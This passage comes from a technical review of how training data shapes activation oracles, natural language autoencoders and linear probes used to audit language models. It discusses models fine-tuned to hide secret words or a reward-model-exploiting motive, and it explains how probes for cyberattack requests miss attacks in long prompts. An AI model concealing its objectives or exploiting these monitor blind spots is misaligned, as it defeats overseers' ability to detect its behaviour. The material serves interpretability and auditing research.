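The original recipe uses three layers, and the prompt includes the layer's number. A layer not used in training therefore gives the explainer both unfamiliar activations and an unfamiliar number. Karvonen and colleagues still found strong classification results at 33% and 66% depth, which the sampler never used. Results were much worse at 0% and 10% depth.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest two causes for the failure at early layers: the activations contain less relevant information, and the oracle was never trained on them. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) helps somewhat to separate these causes, because it tests layers that its tool was trained on. The tool could learn from all six layers tested in Qwen3-4B, from layer 3 to layer 33. Middle-to-late layers still gave the best descriptions, with layer 27 scoring highest on overlap with the correct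 text. Training on an early layer evidently doesn't make it as easy to read as a later one, so lack of training is unlikely to explain the whole failure. The two studies use different models and measures, though, so they can't be combined to estimate how much of the failure it explains.

Unfamiliarity is an even less plausible explanation for a performance gap between two trained layers. Karvonen and colleagues got better answers from 50% depth than from 75% on all three of their tests with secret-keeping models, although training used both equally. Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on different layers of Qwen3-8B and got the best results at layer 22 (62% depth), which beat layer 18 by 0.025 on AObench. Supplying five neighbouring layers at once raised the score a little further, though they say in the conference abstract that multi-layer oracles brought no substantial improvement.

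Explainers with modestly different average scores can differ greatly on one question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model had learned about these biases from documents describing a fictitious Oxford study, and it hid its motive. An autoencoder trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint produced descriptions that mentioned reward-model bias and sometimes named the study. Autoencoders trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model often described individual biases but never mentioned reward models.

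Each of these autoencoders read the layer it was trained on, so a mismatch between training and use doesn't explain the difference. Earlier work on the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias near the midpoint and none at later layers, which suggests that the information is easier to find near the midpoint. Alternatively, the later layers may contain the information, but it may contribute too little to the activation to appear in a short description. In either case, a user with only the later autoencoder would have seen the symptoms without their common cause, even with no hidden dependency.

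Bazzani and Mossing found that an autoencoder can work better on layers it wasn't trained on. They trained one only on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B. On six Taboo models, it named the secret word more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24. When they injected a concept into the target model at layer 12, it also described the concept more reliably from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24. Any penalty for using an unfamiliar layer must have been smaller than the benefit of reading a layer where the information was stronger. Only these six of the twenty Taboo models showed this pattern, so early layers are not generally the better choice.

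This tolerance makes more sense given that each layer adds its result to a running sum, so much of an activation can persist from one layer to the next. Bauer and colleagues observe that activations change direction sharply at the first layer but not between later ones. Activations from most layers would then be fairly similar to those an oracle sees when trained on the middle of the model, while those from the very earliest layers would be quite different. The classification results roughly match this pattern.

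### Target models the explainer never saw

Auditors often want to use an explainer on a fine-tuned copy of the model it was trained on. There is more evidence about this mismatch than about any other, and explainers mostly still work well under it.

Karvonen and colleagues ran their Taboo test on 20 fine-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B. Ordinary chat data made up 90% of the fine-tuning examples, so that the secret word would not be too conspicuous in the activations. The researchers gave each model a prompt demanding the secret word, collected the activations and asked the oracle what the word was. Its accuracy was 21%, as reported earlier. In a second test, the models had to follow an encoded instruction without revealing it. The oracle recovered 59% of these instructions, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

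Torrielli and colleagues provide stronger evidence that such answers come from the activations rather than the surrounding text. They applied existing autoencoders, unchanged, to Taboo models with three different secret words. They compared positions where the text was identical across the models, so text inversion would have given the same answer for all three. At those positions, the descriptions named the model's own word 12% to 25% of the time and another model's word at most 2.8% of the time.

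Differences between two models' activations are even less like the training inputs, because subtraction removes whatever the models have in common. Karvonen and colleagues gave their oracle the differences between an original and a fine-tuned model over the first ten tokens of a harmless request for a joke, and asked it to describe what was happening in the text. An AI agent used ten of the oracle's answers to guess what the fine-tuning had been about, and a grader scored the guess from 1 to 5. The average was about 2, the grade for identifying the right subject, such as finance or medicine. This matched the score of a method designed specifically for activation differences. It was also close to the highest score achievable, because most of the fine-tuned models showed no wider misbehaviour to discover.

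The rescaling in the injection formula probably helps here, since it delivers even a very small difference at full strength.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues repeated the comparison on three other fine-tuned models, using a newly trained oracle and an existing autoencoder. The method designed for differences averaged 3.55, the oracle 3.18 and the autoencoder 2.67, compared with 1.80 for an agent that could only talk to the models. The oracle and the autoencoder therefore provided useful information even though neither had been trained on differences.

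They also measured how far this tolerance goes. An autoencoder's reconstruction score is 1 if it rebuilds activations perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average activation. The table shows how this score changed when they moved the autoencoders from the original model to its Taboo versions, on prompts about the secret word. It also shows how far fine-tuning had shifted the activations, where a shift of 1 is comparable to the usual spread between unrelated prompts.

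| Target model | Median shift in activations | Mean change in reconstruction score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.300 | +0.101 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.263 | −0.019 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.516 | −0.045 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.720 | −0.309 |

The improvement for Qwen is odd. It may come from the score itself, which measures errors against the spread of the original model's activations and so would rise if fine-tuning made the activations more alike. Llama had both the largest shift and the largest loss per unit of shift, so the size of the shift doesn't fully explain the loss. The clearest failure was on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been trained further on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, much of it code. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found the autoencoder for ordinary Qwen2.5 unusable on this model. Saying that an explainer can read "fine-tuned models" is therefore too broad unless the amount of fine-tuning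 is clear.

The design of the explainer may matter as well. *Trained steering vectors may work as activation oracles*, a short report of preliminary results, uses much the same training data as Karvonen and colleagues but trains only a set of vectors to add at each layer. These have about 295,000 parameters, compared with roughly 175 million for the standard oracle, which adapts the network's weights. The smaller oracle was nearly as good on Taboo, but it was worse on PersonaQA and seemed more sensitive to the text that the activations came from. Priming the target model with different text raised the smaller oracle's PersonaQA accuracy from 6.8% to 11.5%. Priming could also have put more information into the activations, so this isn't clear evidence of a dependency. The results do suggest that two tools with nearly the same sampler can differ in how well they handle unfamiliar inputs.

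### When matching the target model makes things worse

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that training an oracle on the activations of a fine-tuned model it can already read can make it worse at reading that model. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words and trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations. They asked three kinds of oracle for the hidden words. The figures below are for models that gave helpful hints and had been fine-tuned only on Taboo data.

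| Activations used to train the oracle | Hidden word named exactly |
|---|---|
| The original model's | 94% |
| Those of a model hiding a different word | 71% |
| Those of a model hiding the same word | 35% |

The oracle that most closely matched the test model did worst. Some of the loss came from training on any Taboo model, since the oracles trained on a different word also scored below 94%. The further drop from 71% to 35% was specific to the word the training model was hiding.

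A plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore a signal that was constant in its training data. If the model hiding "moon" carries some trace of the word in all its activations, that trace is the same whether the correct answer to a training question is "yes" or "no", so the oracle gains nothing by reporting it. The decoder with the context offset similarly learned to subtract the part that all its activations shared.

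The information did reach the oracle. Bersia and Gaintseva trained probes on the oracle's activations, and these could still detect the hidden word when the oracle failed to report it. They traced the failure to changes that training had made in the oracle's middle-to-late layers, where it turns its input into an answer. The effect was weaker for models trained to refuse questions about the word, and all three kinds of oracle did worse on these models. Even there, training an oracle on the matching model did not reliably help. An auditor who retrains an oracle on a suspect model to get a better fit could therefore make it worse at reporting what the model is hiding.

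## How do the training questions and answers shape what an explainer says?

Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles trained on the same questions and answers and differed only in the source of the activations. Most other documented problems come from the text in the training examples: which questions are included, how often each appears, how they are worded and which answers count as correct.

### When one task drowns out the question

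Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several activation oracles for Claude Opus 4.6 in two stages. In the first stage, called PastLens, the model receives an activation from ordinary text and learns to reproduce the 1 to 50 tokens that came before it. In the second, it learns to answer questions about activations, using the LatentQA data. The researchers varied the number of PastLens examples from 16,000 to three million and kept the question training the same.

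These oracles often did about as well as oracles built from an autoencoder, which cost more to train. But on an evaluation called CoT Hints, the oracles with two and three million PastLens examples ignored the question and output guesses at the preceding text. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.) This is one of the clearest sampler effects in the literature, because the oracles differed only in how much PastLens training they had. The correct output in PastLens never depends on a question, so millions of examples give the model practice at producing output without using one.

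A high proportion of such examples doesn't always cause this failure. Predicting nearby text makes up 60% of the original oracle recipe, and those oracles still answer questions. Karvonen and colleagues mix the tasks together, so an oracle has to read each request to know whether to judge a statement or predict missing words. They also compared two oracles trained on 400,000 examples each, one with no text prediction and one with 60%. The second did better on most measures, although it trained on fewer than half as many questions. When Bauer and colleagues instead trained on one group of tasks at a time, their oracles forgot how to do the tasks outside the current group. The order of the tasks may therefore matter more than their proportions, but neither group compared the two directly.

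### Text inversion

Training an oracle to predict nearby text also makes it good at text inversion, which means reconstructing the text from a model's activations. It can judge whether a film review is positive, for example, by reconstructing the words "the cast is wonderful", but anyone who read the review could give the same answer. This is a problem for an auditor who wants to know something that the text doesn't reveal.

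Other parts of the training data also reward text inversion. Karvonen and colleagues noticed that the oracle can solve many of their yes/no tasks by text inversion when it receives activations from the whole text, so they gave it single activations more often. Bauer and colleagues argue that predicting how a web page continues mostly requires knowing the earlier text, not the target model's internal reasoning. When they replaced the web pages with reasoning written by the target model, the AObench score rose from 0.244 to 0.274.

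PersonaQA, the test with invented biographies, comes from *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025). In the basic version, each person's facts match stereotypes associated with their name. A second version shuffles the facts among the people, and a third uses entirely fictional ones. The researchers also tried deliberate text inversion, in which one model reconstructs the prompt from the activations and another answers from the reconstructed text. This method got some answers right on the basic version by relying on stereotypes, but it failed on the other two.

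Karvonen and colleagues used the shuffled version, so text inversion can't easily explain their results. Their open-model oracles were only 14% accurate, but the same models scored only about 5% without oracle training. The low scores may be partly due to the target models, whose activations may not represent the facts very clearly. The target models answered more than 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but only about 55% of yes/no questions about the same facts, which is close to chance.

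Jakkli and colleagues (2026) were less encouraged by their own tests, which they report in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*. They gave the publicly released Qwen3 oracles three tasks in which the nearby text is no help:

- **Arithmetic.** The oracle had to predict the answer to a problem before the target model had written any of it. It gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was.
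- **Flattery.** The target model had changed its answer to suit the user's preference, then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle could not reliably distinguish this reasoning from ordinary reasoning.
- **Missing information.** The oracle received identical snippets of reasoning about complete and incomplete puzzles. It classified the two versions the same way in 53 of 54 cases.

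The oracles were at or near chance on all three tasks, but their training data may not be the cause in every case. In the arithmetic task, the target model may not yet have computed the answer at the positions supplied. In the puzzle task, it may not have detected that anything was missing. The flattery result is better evidence against the oracle, because a probe separated the two kinds of reasoning more successfully using the same activations. However, the researchers tested the probe on its own training data, which exaggerates its accuracy.

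Jakkli and colleagues also asked the oracle why the target model was about to revise its reasoning. About 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific, and a language model could have given roughly half of those from the preceding text alone. The researchers then edited the earlier reasoning so that the target model would change course for a different reason, but kept the tokens the oracle read the same. Whenever the oracle updated its answer correctly, the new answer repeated a keyword from just before those tokens.

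The oracle did much better at naming the words before an activation, the task it was trained on most. It scored 45%, against 19.5% for a language model that saw the text of the same tokens. But the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues trained without text prediction generally did worse, even on secrets that never appear in the text, so removing it from the training data would not necessarily produce deeper answers.

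An oracle can also be right without using the activations, because it is a language model with its own knowledge. Jakkli and colleagues asked their oracles about subjects that Qwen3 refuses to discuss or lies about, such as the persecution of Falun Gong. On some of these prompts, the oracle revealed more with no activations than with real ones. Its knowledge came from the model it was trained from, not from the sampler, although oracle training seems to have made that model less likely to censor its answers.

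### Wording and default answers

Small changes to a question can reverse an oracle's answer. In one case, adding "Hi" before "Does this model provide harmful information?" changed a Qwen3 oracle's answer from "Yes" to "No". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings moved their evaluation scores by about 10% in either direction. In one evaluation, for example, they could ask either why the assistant gave an answer or whether it did so out of ethical concern.

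*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports a larger effect with identical activations. The researchers supplied activations from passages in which the target model had already stated its recommendation, so the oracle should have identified it easily. The oracle was right for 2 of 16 responses when asked "What answer is this model going to give?" and for 7 when asked "What is the model recommending?" It passed the test, which required about 10 correct responses, only when the question listed the possible answers.

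Only the question changed, so lost information can't explain these differences. The researchers suspect that open questions about a future answer are too unlike the oracle's training questions, while a choice between named options is close to its yes/no tasks. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the training data. Ordinary language models are also sensitive to wording, so an oracle probably inherits some of that sensitivity.

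In the original recipe, Karvonen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 20 paraphrases of the question for each yes/no task. These teach the oracle that different wordings can mean the same thing, but only for the kinds of question already in the training data. In their evaluations, the researchers wrote two prompts for each test and used separate validation prompts to choose the better one. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't choose a prompt this way.

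Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for flattery, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, no better than guessing. But its AUC was 0.83, because it tended to give "Yes" a relatively higher score when the target model was flattering the user than when it wasn't.

AUC stands for "area under the curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose an oracle reads six responses and gives them these invented scores:

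| Was the target model flattering the user? | Score for "Yes" minus score for "No" |
|---|---|
| Yes | −0.5 |
| Yes | −1.0 |
| Yes | −2.5 |
| No | −2.0 |
| No | −3.0 |
| No | −4.0 |

Every difference is negative, so the oracle outputs "No" all six times and its accuracy is 50%. But the flattering response scores higher than the honest one in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. If the user counted anything above −1.5 as a "Yes", five of the six answers would be right. The oracle has extracted useful information from the activations, but its cutoff is badly placed. Finding a better cutoff requires examples with known answers, which auditors often lack.

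Karvonen and colleagues included roughly equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" answers, so the default doesn't simply copy the most common training answer. It may come from how they made the negative examples. For most tasks, their code swapped in a wrong label, for instance by asking whether an article about chemistry is about sports. "No" was then the right answer whenever the activations showed no sign of the property in the question. An oracle that can't detect flattery may therefore answer "No" even when flattery is present.

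Bauer and colleagues think this default largely explains why Jakkli and colleagues found near-chance results on flattery. It can't be the whole explanation, because Jakkli and colleagues also measured an AUC of only 0.60 when the oracle received the target model's whole response. But they used just 20 prompts and a larger Qwen model, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

### No way to say "I can't tell"

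According to Karvonen and colleagues, their oracles often answer even when their confidence is low, because they were not trained to express uncertainty. This follows because the training loss is lowest when the oracle gives each answer a probability equal to how often that answer is correct for the same question and activations.

Suppose the activations don't reveal whether the assistant's tone is formal, playful or sarcastic, and each is equally common in training. The best oracle gives each tone a probability of one third and "I can't tell" a probability of zero, because "I can't tell" never appears as a correct answer in training. The oracle therefore names one of the three tones, as fluently as it would if the activations did reveal the tone.

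The LatentQA data probably makes this worse. Bauer and colleagues point out that the target model reads a complicated prompt and the oracle must then answer a question about some detail of it, which the activations often can't supply. The oracle can then lower its loss only by reconstructing the text or guessing. They also object that the questions concern the user's prompt rather than the target model's reasoning, and that an outdated model, OpenAI's o1, wrote them.

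The dataset could also encourage vague answers. In one example, a user asks for a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics, and the training question is how the assistant engages the user. The correct answer mentions the paradoxes but also includes the phrase "sparking curiosity and deeper inquiry", which could describe almost any conversation. An oracle that learns to write such phrases will often sound right without having read anything specific.

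Bauer and colleagues made a dataset from the target model's own reasoning to replace LatentQA. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split each chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from its activations. Replacing only LatentQA with this dataset raised the AObench score from 0.244 to 0.310, averaged over three training runs, which was the largest single improvement in their recipe. The answers also became more specific, although measured hallucination rose at first. Bauer and colleagues attribute this rise to the fact that a grader can more easily catch a false claim when it is specific.

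The swap shows that the questions and answers matter, but not which fault in LatentQA hurt performance most, because the new dataset also differs in how answerable its questions are, what they are about, where the texts come from and which model wrote them. Several parts of AObench also test how well an oracle reads the target model's reasoning, so some of the gain may come from training on material more like the test.

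A different swap had the opposite overall effect. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a model that monitors another model's transcripts for bad behaviour. The researchers trained an oracle on the monitor's training data, with activations substituted for the transcripts, and compared it with an oracle trained on a data mixture designed for activation oracles. The table gives the AUC of each.

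| Evaluation | Oracle mixture | Transcript-based data |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 0.829 | 0.763 |
| Pressure to cause harm | 0.914 | 0.903 |
| Reward hacking | 0.808 | 0.950 |
| WeirdChat | 0.856 | 0.712 |
| Value leakage | 0.838 | 0.755 |
| Mean | 0.849 | 0.817 |

Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. A team that cared only about detecting it would prefer the transcript-based data and have no reason to notice the losses elsewhere.

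Asking an oracle the same question several times can give some sign of whether it is guessing. If it has assigned a probability of one third to each tone, its answer should change between samples. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* compares repeated sampling with asking the oracle to rate its own confidence. In one example, the oracle gave a rating of 100% for both a right answer and a wrong one, while repeated sampling gave 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. For free-text answers, agreement across 20 samples was the best-calibrated measure the researchers tried.

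Bauer and colleagues used the same idea to find secret words. Their oracle named the right word 46.6% of the time. When they kept only the cases in which at least eight of ten samples agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but fewer than a fifth of the cases remained. Agreement can mislead, since an oracle with a fixed default answer will repeat it across samples. In the arithmetic test, "10" and "12" kept appearing whether the true answer was 138 or −8,369.

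### The style a natural language autoencoder starts with

Explainers also pick up the style of their training answers. For example, Karvonen and colleagues asked an oracle for the exact wording of a hidden instruction and got chatty full sentences like those in LatentQA. The style did little harm because they had another model, GPT-4.1, extract the instruction.

Natural language autoencoders get their style from a *warm start*, in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train the verbalizer on descriptions written by Claude Opus 4.5. Without this step, the verbalizer begins as a plain copy of the target model and writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a token. To write each description, Claude reads a text cut off at a random point and lists the four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The last feature must describe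 the very end of the text. For a history text that stops at "Annals of the Jos", Claude's list ends by explaining that the fragment must continue as "Joseon Dynasty".

After the warm start, reinforcement learning rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't require the descriptions to be true or readable. A separate penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving far from the word choices it learned in the warm start. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) credits this penalty and the warm start with keeping the descriptions in fluent English. The finished autoencoders still write in Claude's format, with short paragraphs and bold headings.

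The closing paragraph about the last token also persists. Nearly all descriptions from the released Gemma-3-12B autoencoder have three parts: the kind of document, a quotation from the context with a comment on it, and an account of the final token. Claude had been instructed to include the last part every time, but a reader who didn't know this might conclude that the target model was thinking mainly about the latest word.

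The closing paragraph is more than a leftover habit, though. Deleting it harms the reconstruction far more than deleting the other two paragraphs. That could be only because descriptions without an ending differ from those the reconstructor was trained on. To test this, Zhang and Turner trained an autoencoder whose warm start contained only closing paragraphs. It reached a reconstruction score of 0.67, close to the 0.70 of their ordinary version, so the closing paragraph can carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activation. Claude's instructions introduced the format, and the reconstruction reward then favored keeping it.

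*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) summarises Zhang and Turner's main experiments, which changed only the warm-start descriptions for an autoencoder on Qwen2.5-7B. In one version, every description ended by declaring that Carthage must be destroyed. This regularity was as strict as a sampler can produce, yet it disappeared within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into its descriptions. After 200 of the 780 training steps, only 0.6% of the verbalizer's descriptions still mentioned Carthage. This is probably because descriptions have a length limit, so words that carry no information about the activation take up space that could improve the reconstruction.

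False statements were much harder to remove. Zhang and Turner had Claude write deliberately wrong descriptions, then used another Claude model to judge how many of the verbalizer's claims were true of the text.

| Warm-start descriptions | Final reconstruction score | True claims after warm start | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

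The two autoencoders reconstructed activations almost equally well, but one made true claims roughly ten times as often as the other. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to remove habits that make reconstruction worse and leave most others unchanged. A false description can still help the reconstructor if it is wrong in a consistent way or includes a few correct details. Claude usually quoted the final word correctly even when it invented everything else.

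The warm start doesn't explain all the false claims, because their share rose during reinforcement learning even with ordinary descriptions. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* also finds that unsupported details increase under the standard training method. The increase was smaller when the researchers rewarded descriptions for distinguishing between whole distributions of possible activations, so the standard reward is probably part of the cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude autoencoders, which suggests the problem also varies between models or training setups.

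More training can also make an autoencoder less useful for audits. Bazzani and Mossing report that all their evaluations improved early in training, but some of the auditing evaluations later got worse. If every autoencoder has the same warm start, the warm start's influence is easy to miss, because the reconstruction score can't be used to detect it.

### The model that supplies the activations

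Auditors usually have the suspect model but no version from before the suspect behaviour appeared. If they train an oracle on that model, its training data may include no activations without the behaviour. As described earlier, oracles trained on a model hiding a word were worse at naming that word. Bersia and Gaintseva also tested such oracles on a model that hid both "leaf" and "moon". The oracle trained on the "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. The word an oracle has trouble naming therefore depends on which word was hidden by the model that supplied its training activations.

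This failure is also hard to detect from the oracle's answers. The failing oracles often gave most of the probability to a wrong word, so an auditor who relied on confidence or agreement between samples could easily accept it.

Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found a similar effect with behaviours that the target models did not try to hide. They used versions of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, trained to have one of two quirks, a preference for Italian food or a fixation on military submarines. Each quirk had seven versions, which showed it equally often but had learned it by different methods. They trained one oracle from an Italian-food model, one from a submarine model and one from a model with neither quirk. They then gave the oracles activations from prompts unrelated to the quirks, and a language model tried to identify each quirk from the oracles' answers.

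The Italian-food oracle was consistently worse than the other two at revealing a preference for Italian food, but it detected the submarine models about as well as the quirk-free oracle did. The submarine oracle had the opposite weakness. On Gemma-2-9B models with secret words, each oracle was again worst at reading the model it was trained from. None of the oracles, including one trained on ordinary Gemma, could name the words from unrelated prompts, so the test with those prompts could not have shown whether an oracle was worse at reading its own model.

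Fornasiere and colleagues also think that the oracle learns to ignore a signal that its training answers never mention. In simplified form, the activation for a prompt x in the Italian-food model is

h(x) = μ + q(x) + d(x)

Here μ is the model's average activation, q(x) is the part related to Italian food, and d(x) is the part specific to the prompt. The training answers depend only on d(x), so the oracle learns to ignore the rest. Unlike the constant trace suggested earlier for the hidden words, q(x) can vary, for example by being stronger on prompts about food, as long as it is present throughout training and no answer depends on it.

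This would be a sampler effect, with the model's quirk as the regularity. But the Gemma oracles started as copies of models that had learned never to say the secret word, so they may instead have retained that behaviour. The OLMo results are harder to explain this way, since nothing would have led those models to avoid the subject of Italian food. Bersia and Gaintseva's results also favour the sampler explanation, because removing the changes that oracle training had made to layers 18 to 23 restored the hidden word's probability more than removing the changes to any other group of layers.

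In half of their OLMo tests, Fornasiere and colleagues subtracted the activations of the model each oracle was trained from. For the Italian-food oracle, this could remove much of the Italian-food signal before the oracle received the activations, which may explain part of its blind spot. The tests without subtraction are therefore the fairer comparison, and the blind spot appeared there too. The researchers also tested an extreme case, in which the quirk was fully present from the start of oracle training. An oracle trained while a behaviour is still weak might do better.

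Natural language autoencoders may be less vulnerable to this effect. The autoencoder that exposed the reward-model bias in Claude Haiku 3.5 began as a copy of the biased model, yet its descriptions mentioned the bias more often as training went on. This may be because an autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations from its descriptions. If a signal varies from one activation to the next, a verbalizer that leaves it out makes the reconstruction worse, whereas training doesn't penalize an oracle for ignoring a signal that none of its training answers mention.

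## What do probes and sparse autoencoders take for granted from their training samples?

A user can check an activation explainer by asking it the same question in two ways, but probes and sparse autoencoders return only numbers, so they can't be checked this way. Their samplers are simpler because there are no questions or answers to word, but they still determine which token is read, what text surrounds it, how long the text is and how common each class is.

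### How the sampler enters a probe's score

A linear probe computes

score = w · h + b

and answers "yes" if the score is above zero. Here h is the activation, w holds the probe's weights, and b is a constant called the bias. We can also think of w as a direction, since the score rises as the activation moves along it.

In the simplest case, the activations of the two classes form bell-shaped clouds that differ only in where they are centred. The best probe then has a formula:

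w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

b = −½ w · (μ₁ + μ₀) + ln(π / (1 − π))

μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of the positive and negative examples, Σ describes how activations spread out within a class, and π is the proportion of positives. Some researchers leave out Σ and use the difference μ₁ − μ₀ as the direction.

Every quantity on the right-hand side comes from the training sample. Suppose all the training activations were taken from the final token, and activations at another position differ from them by a constant vector p. Every score at that position then shifts by w · p. If positives averaged +2 in training and negatives averaged −2, a shift of −5 moves the averages to −3 and −7. The probe now classifies almost every example as negative, although its AUC is unchanged because the ranking is the same.

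A template (fixed wording around each example) has a similar effect on b if both classes share it. If only one class has it, the template becomes part of μ₁ − μ₀ and therefore of w, so the probe partly detects the template. Text length affects probes that average over tokens, because a few revealing tokens count for less in a longer text. The last term of b depends on the class ratio.

### A threshold set on balanced classes

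A hypothetical probe detects messages that ask for help with a cyberattack. Its score averages 1.645 for attack requests and −1.645 for other messages, measured in standard deviations within each class. The team trains it on equal numbers of each, so the last term of b is zero and the cut-off is 0, midway between the averages. The probe catches 95% of attack requests and wrongly flags 5% of other messages, with an AUC of 0.99.

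In use, only one message in 1,000 is an attack. Out of 100,000 messages, the probe flags 95 of the 100 attacks and 4,995 of the 99,900 others. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that are attacks, is 95/5,090, or 1.9%.

The formula for b gives a corrected cut-off. When π is 0.001, the formula's last term is −6.91 instead of 0. Dividing 6.91 by 3.29, the distance between the two averages, gives a new cut-off of 2.10.

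| Cut-off | Attacks caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 99,900 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, for balanced classes | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 2.10, for 1 attack in 1,000 | 32 | 9 | 78% |

The new cut-off makes the fewest errors in total, 77 instead of 5,000, but it misses two thirds of the attacks. A team that worries more about missed attacks might choose a cut-off between the old and new ones. No cut-off could catch 95 attacks with only nine false alarms, because the scores of the two classes overlap. The old cut-off was badly placed because it depended on the training ratio, but the overlap is a limit of the probe itself.

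Training on unequal classes can also help. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, compared probes trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives with probes trained on the same positives but many more negatives (1,750 for detecting spam and 340 for detecting dishonesty). With only 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised the average AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains shrank to 0.000 and 0.007.

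This is compatible with the threshold example, because the extra negatives probably improved w by giving better estimates of μ₀ and Σ. They could do little to distort b, since Tyagi and Heimersheim weighted the training loss of their linear probes so that both classes counted equally. With five spam emails and 1,750 others, for example, each spam email counted 350 times as much as each non-spam email.

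The study also tested on equal numbers of positives and negatives, and reported measures that do not depend on b, namely the AUC and the share of positives caught at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If only one message in 1,000 were positive, a probe that caught every positive at that false-alarm rate would have a precision of about 9%. The study supports training on many negatives, but a user would still have to set the cut-off for the rate of positives expected in use.

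Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o mini write additional positives. Doubling the number of positives this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but performance declined when they multiplied the number of positives by 10 or 20. They suggest that the probes had started to overfit to GPT-4o mini's style. If most positives share a style that no negatives have, that style enters w just as a template found in only one class does.

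### Trained on short texts, used on long ones

Google DeepMind ran into a severe problem with prompt length while developing probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained most of their probes on short prompts, with attacks of fewer than 10,000 tokens. They then tested the probes on requests surrounded by code from GitHub repositories, where the harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

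| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest running average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Attention, best window of 10 tokens | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |

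An attention probe takes a weighted average over tokens and learns which tokens to weight more heavily. The "best window" version computes this average for every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest.

The short and long tests contain different attack requests, so length may not account for the whole rise from 13.69% to 99.13%. The third and fourth rows are a better comparison because they show two probes of the same design tested on the same long prompts. Including long prompts in training cut the share of missed attacks from 87.88% to 1.34%. The activations therefore contained the information needed to detect the attacks, and nearly all of the first attention probe's failure came from its training sample.

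Part of that failure may come from the cut-off, which Kramár and colleagues chose using short prompts. The first attention probe raised no false alarms on long ordinary prompts, which suggests its scores were generally lower on long texts. A lower cut-off might have caught some of the missed attacks.

Averaging the linear probe's scores over a long prompt can hide an attack. Suppose each token of an attack request scores +4 and every other token scores −1. If a 200-token prompt contains 60 attack tokens, its average is +0.5 and the probe flags it. With the same 60 tokens in a 900,000-token prompt, the average is −0.9997, almost the same as the −1 average of a prompt with no attack.

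The probe in the second row of the table supports this explanation. It is also trained as an averaging probe, but in use it takes a running average dominated by the last few tokens and keeps the highest value. It misses only 1.73% of long attacks, so a linear probe trained on short texts can still recognise attack tokens in long ones, and the main problem was averaging over the whole prompt.

Keeping the highest value creates the opposite problem, because a longer text has more chances to produce a high score by accident. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of setting off a false alarm, a 200-token text would set one off 0.02% of the time and a 900,000-token text 59% of the time. Kramár and colleagues tested one design that kept only the highest-scoring token for each part of the probe. It missed none of the long attacks but raised false alarms on 43.97% of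 long ordinary prompts.

The ten-token windows largely avoided both problems without any training on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much.

### Which tokens the probe reads

Many probes learn a direction w from the final token alone, but a user may later want to apply it to every token in a text. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this with directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. On the final token, the directions had AUCs between 0.957 and 0.983. When they applied the same directions to every token and kept the highest score, the AUC fell by 0.043 to 0.101.

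They also averaged the activations across the text and refitted w to those averages. The AUC changed by between −0.016 and +0.015, so averaging lost very little information. This suggests that some of the larger loss came from using a final-token direction at other tokens. But the comparison also changes how the scores are combined, and keeping only the highest score may lose information whatever direction is used. Directions fitted to averages and scored by the highest token were also never better than the final-token reading. Fitting a direction to activations from all positions would have separated the two explanations more cleanly, but Sadeghi and Becker did not do this.

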